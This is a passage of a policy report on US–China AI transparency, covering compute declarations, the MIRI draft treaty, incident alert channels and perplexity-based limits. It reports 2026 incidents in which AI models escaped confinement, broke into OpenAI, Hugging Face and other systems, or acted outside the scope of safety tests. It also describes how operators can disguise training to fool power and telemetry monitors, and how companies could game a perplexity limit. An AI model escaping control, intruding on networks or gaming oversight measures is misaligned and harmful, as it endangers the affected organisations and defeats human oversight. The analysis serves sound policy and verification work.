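The sender could instead say only that the run used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. At the same speed, utilisation and duration, this range fits anywhere from about 32,000 to 320,000 chips. If satellites can see the site, the rival already knows much more about the hardware than this range reveals. The rival would still learn that the chips are training a large model, which satellite images cannot show.

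A site list might put 60,000 of the chips at one address and 40,000 at another. The rival could then work out that the two sites together could complete a run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and that destroying the first site would remove 60% of the capacity. It couldn't tell whether the run had happened, because the chips might have been used to answer customers' questions instead.

Much of the information in a compute declaration is already public for well-known sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Nebraska data centre has the computing power of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 237 megawatts of capacity for its computers, though its suggestion that Google DeepMind uses the site is speculation. An official list would therefore add the most information about sites that outsiders have missed, but a government has the most reason to omit those sites.

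The two sides would also have to agree on units. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed to convert other chips into "H100-equivalents", while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses the 16-bit speed. So 100,000 H100-equivalents in the example could mean a run of 3 × 10²⁶ or 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

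### What a compute figure misses

Even an accurate compute figure is an imperfect sign of what a model can do. *An International Agreement* puts the training compute of DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, little more than 1% of the run in the example. A notification system covering only the very largest runs would have given Washington no warning of R1, which alarmed it in January 2025.

Compute figures also go out of date as techniques improve. Even if the compute needed to train a given model fell only threefold each year, the low end of the range Barnett cites, a developer could match the model in the example with less than 10²⁶ FLOP after little more than a year. Progress can also come in jumps. Research cited in the same draft agreement found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

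The cost of using models has fallen even faster. On some benchmarks, the price of reaching a given score has fallen more than tenfold a year. A country that kept the same chips for a year could end up able to run many more copies of an equally capable model, with no change in its declaration.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to define a training run. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. Developers can spread this work over many sessions after the main run, and much of the computing goes into the attempts, which resemble ordinary use of the model. A rule that covered only the main run would let a developer add a great deal of capability without sending a notice.

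Models can also give better answers if they compute for longer when someone uses them. A training notice would miss this, though a chip count would show how much of it a country could do. Training figures also understate the compute behind a distilled model, which learns from a stronger model, because they leave out the much larger run that produced the stronger one. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that Chinese laboratories were using distillation to make up for their shortage of compute.

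Most of these errors make a country that is catching up look weaker than it is. A government that relied on compute figures might relax and then be surprised by its rival's next release. The case for using them anyway is that a developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, while nobody can confidently predict the finished model's capabilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends that governments be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold value when the technology changes.

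### Reports to one's own government

Governments have already required confidential reports about large training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to notify the federal government when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, the top speed of the 100,000 chips in the example, had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

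The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. R1 would have fallen below this threshold too. The Commission must publish a list of the most powerful models, while protecting trade secrets.

The two rules show that a government can define a threshold that companies can apply to their own runs, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if the report went to a rival. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that a domestic regulator and a treaty verifier need substantially different things from controls on chips. A regulator can demand documents and fine a company that lies, but Beijing could do neither to an American company. It would also have to consider whether Washington had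 altered the company's figures before passing them on. A company also has little reason to fear that its regulator will build a competing model, so the domestic rules can't show whether a notice would provoke a race.

Domestic reports could still be a useful first step, because a government can exchange only the figures it has. The repeal of Biden's order removed one source of those figures and showed how quickly a new president can end a reporting duty that rests on a predecessor's order. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) relied heavily on the order when they compared 44 American and Chinese documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, and they had to add a note that it no longer applied. A Chinese negotiator offered American notifications on the same legal basis would have reason to ask how long they would last.

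### Checking a declaration

Production and sales records are the best check on a national chip total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. The method works because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan packages most of the chips, and three firms make the specialised memory. But the records often don't show where a chip is, and as China makes more of its own chips, outsiders will depend more on records that Beijing controls.

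Satellite images can confirm large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looks for data centres in them. In its test sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller sites. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its capacity fairly well. Epoch AI's estimates, which it models from cooling equipment, came to between 77% and 118% of other figures where those were available. The group had adjusted its model using some of the same data, so errors might be larger at new sites. It once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands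 of chips have no obvious cooling fans outside.

A data centre's power use can show whether its chips are training a model. During a typical large run, the chips repeatedly compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. A meter on the incoming cable can detect this pattern. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter that took at least two readings a second caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

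An operator can disguise the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The most extreme version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute checks, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, disguised training also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result.

Kimpson and colleagues did not test the method at a real data centre, and they warn that other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm. The day-long test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so running it every day at 100 innocent sites would produce about 37 false alarms a year. A government would need a way to rule these out before treating an alarm as proof of cheating.

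*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested measurements taken closer to the chip, recording the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Software then distinguished training from ordinary model use and from non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. The study also tested four ways of disguising training, and a detector prepared for disguises caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four. But a verifier is unlikely to get this close to every chip in a data centre.

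Inspectors could instead use readings that chips already report about themselves, as in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Kimpson and colleagues cite a test in which such readings identified training with 98.2% accuracy. When the operator disguised the work, accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43% and 87%. An operator who controls the machines could also send false readings.

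Attestation, in which a chip signs a record of its work with a secret key built into the hardware, would make such fakes harder. *An International Agreement* cites an estimate that a version able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Each country would also have to trust the chip's maker, and Beijing would have little reason to accept signatures from Nvidia chips, or Washington those from Huawei chips.

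*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using a device that both sides trust to record the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could later check the record against the operator's account. The device is still a design, and it would not help inspectors find undeclared chips.

Inspectors inside a site can count the chips and repeat part of a declared run to check that they get the same result, although repeating a run requires access to the developer's code and data. More convincing inspections also expose more, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

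Hidden sites remain the largest gap. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out the existence of an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the speed and utilisation in the example, 10,000 chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days but would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶. A higher threshold is therefore much easier to enforce, but it misses more of the models that could surprise a rival.

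### The strictest proposal

*An International Agreement*, a 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows what declarations might look like if governments wanted to stop the race altogether. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit below what R1 used. Governments would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it started and estimate its size. They would also give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

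The draft would also prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. A cluster of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, it would take about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴. The limit would therefore not affect hobbyists, but it would make a secret training run large enough to be banned impractically slow.

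Satellites can't enforce a limit this low, because they reliably detect only sites hundreds of times larger. MIRI would rely on each government to search its own territory using sales records, interviews and police, while foreign inspectors watched. MIRI concedes in its draft that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be difficult. The plan would work best if both governments wanted it to, but then they would already have less to fear from each other.

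Each government would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, listing locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers, and would then update it at least every 90 days. MIRI cites START I, the 1991 US–Soviet arms treaty, as a precedent. As part of that treaty, the two sides exchanged the coordinates and diagrams of weapons sites in a classified agreement. Unlike data centres, some of those weapons, such as submarines and mobile missiles, could move after the exchange.

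In the draft, MIRI regards some of this vulnerability as useful because other countries could more easily watch and disable chips in a few known places, which would discourage a government from breaking the agreement. In a crisis, though, the register would also serve as a list of targets. Hendrycks's plan for deterrence by sabotage has the same drawback.

Frequent updates matter because warning times could shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI during which the supply of compute keeps growing. As compute grows, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In one example, cooperation is sustainable for just under 19 months.

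A system meant only to reduce surprise could be much less demanding. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed would begin oversight at 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's reporting threshold. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two governments start with regular exchanges of information about risks and consider limits only after they have built some trust.

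NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, rejects counting and capping AI as if it were a weapon. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology for which countries compete over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. This is a strong objection to MIRI's caps but a weaker one to declarations without caps, because a chip count is useful if countries are competing for compute. NIPP also argues that China, being behind, gains by slowing everyone else down. That would make Washington suspicious of any Chinese proposal for limits.

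### Whether a notice would speed up the race

News that a rival has begun a very large training run could prompt a government to order a larger one. The American participants in RAND's exercises often wanted more investment after reading about a Chinese AGI programme, but a routine notice would contain much less information than the plan they read about.

A notice would also add little to what American companies already advertise. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in July 2025 a one-gigawatt data centre that would cover an area almost the size of Manhattan. Chinese officials can already learn from such announcements that American companies are planning very large runs. Washington would probably learn more from Chinese notices, because China publishes less about its sites, so notices may be more likely to spur the American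 side to speed up.

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) find it unclear how disclosure affects racing. A race might be fiercest when governments overestimate each other, but more disclosure might not correct the overestimates. They see other security risks as a stronger reason for caution. A rival could prepare countermeasures, target a weakness, or act more boldly once it knew what the other side lacked. A detailed site list could help it do all three, but a yes-or-no notice would help little.

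Delaying a notice would make it less provocative. If a government announced a 90-day run three months after it ended, its rival would learn of the run six months after it began, too late to sabotage it. But the delay would also make the notice less useful as a warning. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a continuing race, rivals facing an intermediate risk of disaster hold back only if they can see each other's progress quickly enough.

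Wide bands would conceal small leads, and in the simplest race models, knowledge of such leads is most dangerous between hostile rivals. Wide bands could also create false alarms. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP is only slightly larger than one of 9 × 10²⁶, but with tenfold bands it would look like a jump to a new band. The MIRI draft cites a 2024 estimate that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, each country would enter a new band about every year and a half. The governments could reduce the risk of false alarms by agreeing in advance on when they expected this to happen.

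Reciprocity ensures that neither side gives up information for nothing, and either can stop if the other does. But the weaker side would still learn that it is behind. That may matter less than it seems for chip totals, because published estimates already put the American lead in compute at fivefold to tenfold. Totals reported in tenfold bands would probably confirm roughly what Beijing believes, but exact totals could show that the gap was larger than it feared.

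A neutral body could hold the exact figures and release only the bands. The European Commission already does a small part of this job, since American and Chinese companies that offer large models in Europe must notify it. But neither Washington nor Beijing chose the Commission for this role, and Beijing might doubt that an American ally would keep its secrets. The technical body in MIRI's draft would not be suitable, because it would pass information about declared runs to both governments. Any holder of the full data would also be an obvious target for spies.

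Governments could use a cryptographic commitment to avoid sharing their full data at first. Each would compute a short code from its complete chip list and deposit only the code. The code would reveal nothing about the list, but any later change to the list would produce a different code. During a dispute, a government could disclose the list and prove that it had not changed it since the deposit. Inspectors would still have to check whether the original list was accurate.

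## Sharing test results, capability measures and incident alerts

Compute figures measure an input, and can be a very poor guide to a model's capabilities. Governments could instead tell each other what their models can do, how they test them for danger, or when one has caused an accident, without explaining how the models were built. The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work.

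### The 2026 talks

After the Beijing summit in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping AI models away from non-state actors. Brookings records that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington issued no parallel statement.

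On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. He then told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Sedensky reported that Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". The talks left out chip export controls, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

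Beijing accepted a channel within a week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely on the dialogue and the channel. Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should play to their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also called for joint efforts against AI misuse and for keeping AI under human control.

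In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command, and set up a direct channel for prompt alerts, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

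| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November" | "In November" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to it | The official text keeps "AI" |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange | Not in the public summary |
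| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says the leaders agreed | AI should stay "always under human control" |

The last row is the least certain. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks contained the agreement Bessent described. The Chinese wording, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), is broader and doesn't mention weapons. A narrower promise has firmer precedent, since Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

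Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had announced a date for the November exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). AsiaOne's report on Shenzhen doesn't mention a session of the dialogue or a working channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The published statements don't define a reportable incident or specify who would staff the channel or what the recipient of an alert should do. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what kinds of notifications each side would give. Bessent's November speech gave no start date, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026).

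### What an alert would have to achieve

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 were of the kind a government might need to report. A group of models that OpenAI was training escaped from their confined environment in July, then broke into the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for open models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* also lists three organisations that Anthropic's models compromised, and incidents in which Google's Gemini and the Chinese laboratory Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted outside the intended scope of safety tests. OpenAI separately disclosed that a model had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June, but said it found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients.

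If one of these models had broken into a Chinese power company, the company's defenders would have seen an intrusion from American computers, which could look the same as an attack by American intelligence. If Beijing received an alert that the break-in was an accident, it would still have to decide whether to believe the alert.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It expects Washington to send an alert after 80% of accidents and a false alert as cover for 20% of attacks. An alert then lowers Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 20%, while the absence of an alert raises it to 80%. If both sides expect the channel to work, the absence of an alert is therefore more alarming than it was before the channel existed.

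Companies may also discover accidents too late. If Washington could warn of just 40% of accidents in time, an alert would lower the estimated chance of an attack only to 33%, and silence would raise it to 57%. Faster detection inside companies would make the channel more useful, even if the two governments trusted each other no more.

Detail makes an alert more believable. If Washington has to say which network addresses the model is using and how to block it, an alert that falsely describes an attack as an accident would help Beijing stop the attack, so an attacker has less reason to send one. The same details would help Beijing after a genuine accident. A vague alert would reveal less about the laboratory but would also reassure Beijing less.

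In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice. He thinks this could lead one side to mistake a technical failure for an attack. A threshold based on effects, such as any unauthorised entry into a network in the other country, would be easier to apply than one based on how dangerous a model is. It would also reveal less, because the victim can often see the effects anyway.

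Staffing matters because the two countries have failed to reach each other before. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told them that designated contacts, incident classifications and emergency procedures could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks the system requires only that the two countries recognize their shared vulnerabilities, not that they trust each other. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the governments would use the system effectively and points out that it lacks a role for private companies. He also expects it to do little to reduce the competition, so it would mainly benefit crisis stability.

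### A standing dialogue

A telephone line does not decide what counts as an incident. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), propose a permanent body with four functions:

1. It would develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents, which would supply the missing threshold.
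2. The two sides would routinely share information on risks, incidents and domestic rules.
3. They would establish procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
4. After an incident, they would consult and review what had happened.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that dialogues can last when the two sides meet regularly, keep the agenda narrow and both get something useful from the talks.

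The maritime talks are a mixed precedent. China cancelled a round in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and the talks resumed only in 2024. An AI dialogue could also stop during a crisis over Taiwan, when governments would most need to tell accidents from attacks. Keeping the alert line separate from the meetings might help it survive a boycott.

The four functions also carry different risks. A notification can cover only what happened on the victim's network, but reviewers would naturally ask how the model escaped. An honest answer would reveal details of the laboratory's security and perhaps how it trains its agents. The governments could limit the review to the alert itself, including whether it arrived in time and whether the recipient understood it.

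Asia Society sees a more basic obstacle, which it calls the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the people who know most about testing advanced models often have little power to make decisions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has the most testing expertise in the American government but cannot regulate anyone. In China, no body has clear authority to judge the risks of the country's most advanced models. An alert might therefore have to pass from a company to technical officials and then to someone with the authority to contact a foreign government.

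Accounts of the 2024 talks in Geneva differ on what went wrong. Brookings writes that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society writes that generalists without the necessary technical expertise staffed the channel. Both recommend including technical specialists and officials with authority in the next round.

### When talks double as intelligence

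Some American supporters of the dialogue value it for what it could reveal about China. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that talking was "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

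Chu was trying to persuade Americans that the talks were worth having, but Chinese officials can read her remarks too. If American diplomats hope to learn what China has failed at and how to exploit its weaknesses, Beijing has good reason to send people who know little or to share only what is already public. Coe and Vaynman documented the same problem in arms control, where states fear what inspectors might learn.

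Other American statements give Beijing more grounds for suspicion. In June, Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had sought the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and expected Washington to tighten its controls on China's AI development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips.

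The US government also withholds some information. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified benchmark to determine which models have dangerous cyber abilities. According to Asia Society, officials worried that publishing its thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. If Chinese officials asked what the United States considers a dangerous model, they might get only a general answer.

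China agreed to an incident channel two months after Chu spoke, despite these suspicions. The suspicions may still limit what each side says in the talks. If Beijing later sent senior engineers who discussed unpublished failures, the intelligence objection would look weaker.

### Exchanging tests before scores

The exchanges that Brookings recommends would focus on how each side tests models for offensive hacking skills, help with weapons, or unreliability that could damage critical infrastructure. They would be "parallel", a term from the researcher Matt Sheehan, meaning that neither side would adopt a safeguard only because the other had promised to do so. Neither would therefore have to verify that the other had kept its promise.

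Sharing a testing method reveals less about a country's position than sharing a result. If American officials explain how to test whether a model can find flaws in the software that controls power stations, Chinese officials learn how to run such a test, but not whether the best American model passes. If the Americans add that their best model solved 70% of the tasks, the Chinese also learn how far ahead or behind their own models are.

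Test methods do reveal what a government fears. If a country has built 40 tests for attacks on its electricity grid and two for attacks on its banks, a rival can infer roughly where it feels exposed. A threshold reveals even more, because it shows how much capability the government thinks its defences can withstand. The two governments could reveal less by starting with dangers that worry them both. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest technical subject, since neither country wants such knowledge to spread to others, while Chinese hacking makes cyber operations harder to discuss.

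Test questions can also be used for training, and reinforcement learning on a large set of automatically graded hacking tasks could teach a model to hack. A government could share its general testing procedure, including how long testers should try and what tools the model should have, while keeping its own tasks secret. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, similarly suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details.

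Test results are more useful when both sides use the same methods. A claim that a model "failed" means little if the testers gave it ten minutes and no tools. With agreed methods, each country could test its own models and report only whether they had crossed a shared danger threshold. That would reduce surprise without revealing small leads, though a dishonest developer could still test a weaker version of its model.

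### A shared measure of capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, could describe progress without referring to any particular danger.

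A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text. Perplexity is the mathematical constant *e* raised to the power of that loss, and a lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

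Comparing perplexity across companies takes care, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 400. One divides the passage into 250 tokens, so its average loss is 1.6 and its perplexity is about 5. The other divides it into 200 tokens, so its average loss is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. Laboratories could avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which is the same for both models.

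On 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which records its base models' loss on OpenAI code they had not seen. Base models have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or complete tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training resources, would suggest a slowdown.

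A foreign intelligence agency could learn more by combining the record with estimates of compute. Suppose that ten times as much compute lowers loss by 0.1 if methods stay the same. Lowering loss by 0.14 in a year would then require 25 times as much compute. If satellite images suggest that the company used only five times as much, better methods must account for the other factor of five. The agency would know that better methods existed, though not what they were. In Deck and Kimbrough's experiment, news of this kind encouraged players to try again.

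The record showed an acceleration, whereas a slowdown could have calmed a rival. OpenAI added that AI could conceivably bring a sudden surge of advances in this kind of training as soon as 2027. Rendall and colleagues thought a preventive attack more likely if a rival's AI was evidently improving itself rapidly. One curve is not proof of rapid self-improvement, but it is more precise evidence than a company's general boasts.

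Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A laboratory that had reached the perplexity limit for its base model could still use reinforcement learning to teach it to complete tasks, which would increase its abilities without changing the official measure.

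A limit would also change how companies game benchmarks. They usually want to score well, but a company close to a limit would want its model to seem worse at prediction. It could leave much of the relevant kind of text out of the training data. A government trying to deter a rival might instead want to exaggerate its model's ability. An outsider could not tell from a single number which was happening.

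OpenAI's published figures are also hard to check, because the company used its own private code as the test text. A shared text would allow comparisons, but it would have to stay secret until the test so that developers couldn't train on it. American analysts could measure the perplexity of an open Chinese model themselves, but Chinese analysts would need help from OpenAI or Anthropic to check those companies' models.

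Kaplan's objections are strong reasons not to use perplexity alone as a limit, but they matter less if governments only want an early sign that the pace of AI progress has changed. Even then, a flat curve is weak evidence of a slowdown, because progress may have moved to a kind of training that the curve doesn't measure.

### What American states already require

Some American disclosures will reach Beijing without any agreement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and manage severe risks. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation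 of the New York law is $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

A published framework gives Chinese officials some of the information they would get from an exchange of testing methods. They can see which dangers an American company looks for and which safeguards it promises. The company can describe those safeguards without publishing its training methods or most sensitive tests, and China doesn't have to disclose anything in return.

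The incident reports are less visible because SB 53 sends them to California's Office of Emergency Services and exempts them from public records requests. From 2027, the office must publish anonymised summaries every year. These might show that accidents were becoming more common, but they would come far too late to explain a break-in.

The deadlines are also too long for an incident channel. A model can move through a network in minutes, and the victim may have to decide within hours whether another state is attacking. SB 53 sets a 24-hour deadline when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a break-in at a foreign company might not meet that test. Washington would need its own way to hear from companies quickly.

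### How the disclosures compare

| Disclosure | Surprise it could reduce | What a rival could copy | What it could expose | How a rival could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alert | An accident that looks like an attack | Almost nothing | Poor containment, and sometimes a model's hacking ability | Against its own network records |
| Testing methods | Disagreement over what counts as dangerous | Tests, which can double as training tasks | What the sender fears | By using them |
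| Test results | A jump in a particular ability | Little, except the knowledge that it is possible | Strengths and gaps | By testing any model it can use |
| Perplexity series | A change in the pace of progress | Little, except the knowledge that better methods may exist | A stall or a sudden advance | With open weights, or the developer's help |
| Published safety framework | Uncertainty about a company's precautions | Safety practices | The dangers a company takes most seriously | Partly, by comparing it with the company's conduct |
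| Confidential incident report | None until an official shares it | Nothing | Nothing abroad, unless it leaks | It cannot |

An incident alert is most useful in the first hours, when the recipient can compare it with activity on its own network. Test results and perplexity figures could still correct a mistaken view of the race months later, though a delay would make them less useful as a warning.

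Independent auditors could make some of the other disclosures easier to believe. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Beijing would have little reason to trust an auditor hired by an American company, but someone outside the company would at least have a chance to catch a false statement.

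An equal exchange of test results would probably teach Beijing more than Washington as long as China's best models remain open and America's remain closed. If Chinese companies began keeping their weights private, Washington would have more to gain from the exchange than it does now.
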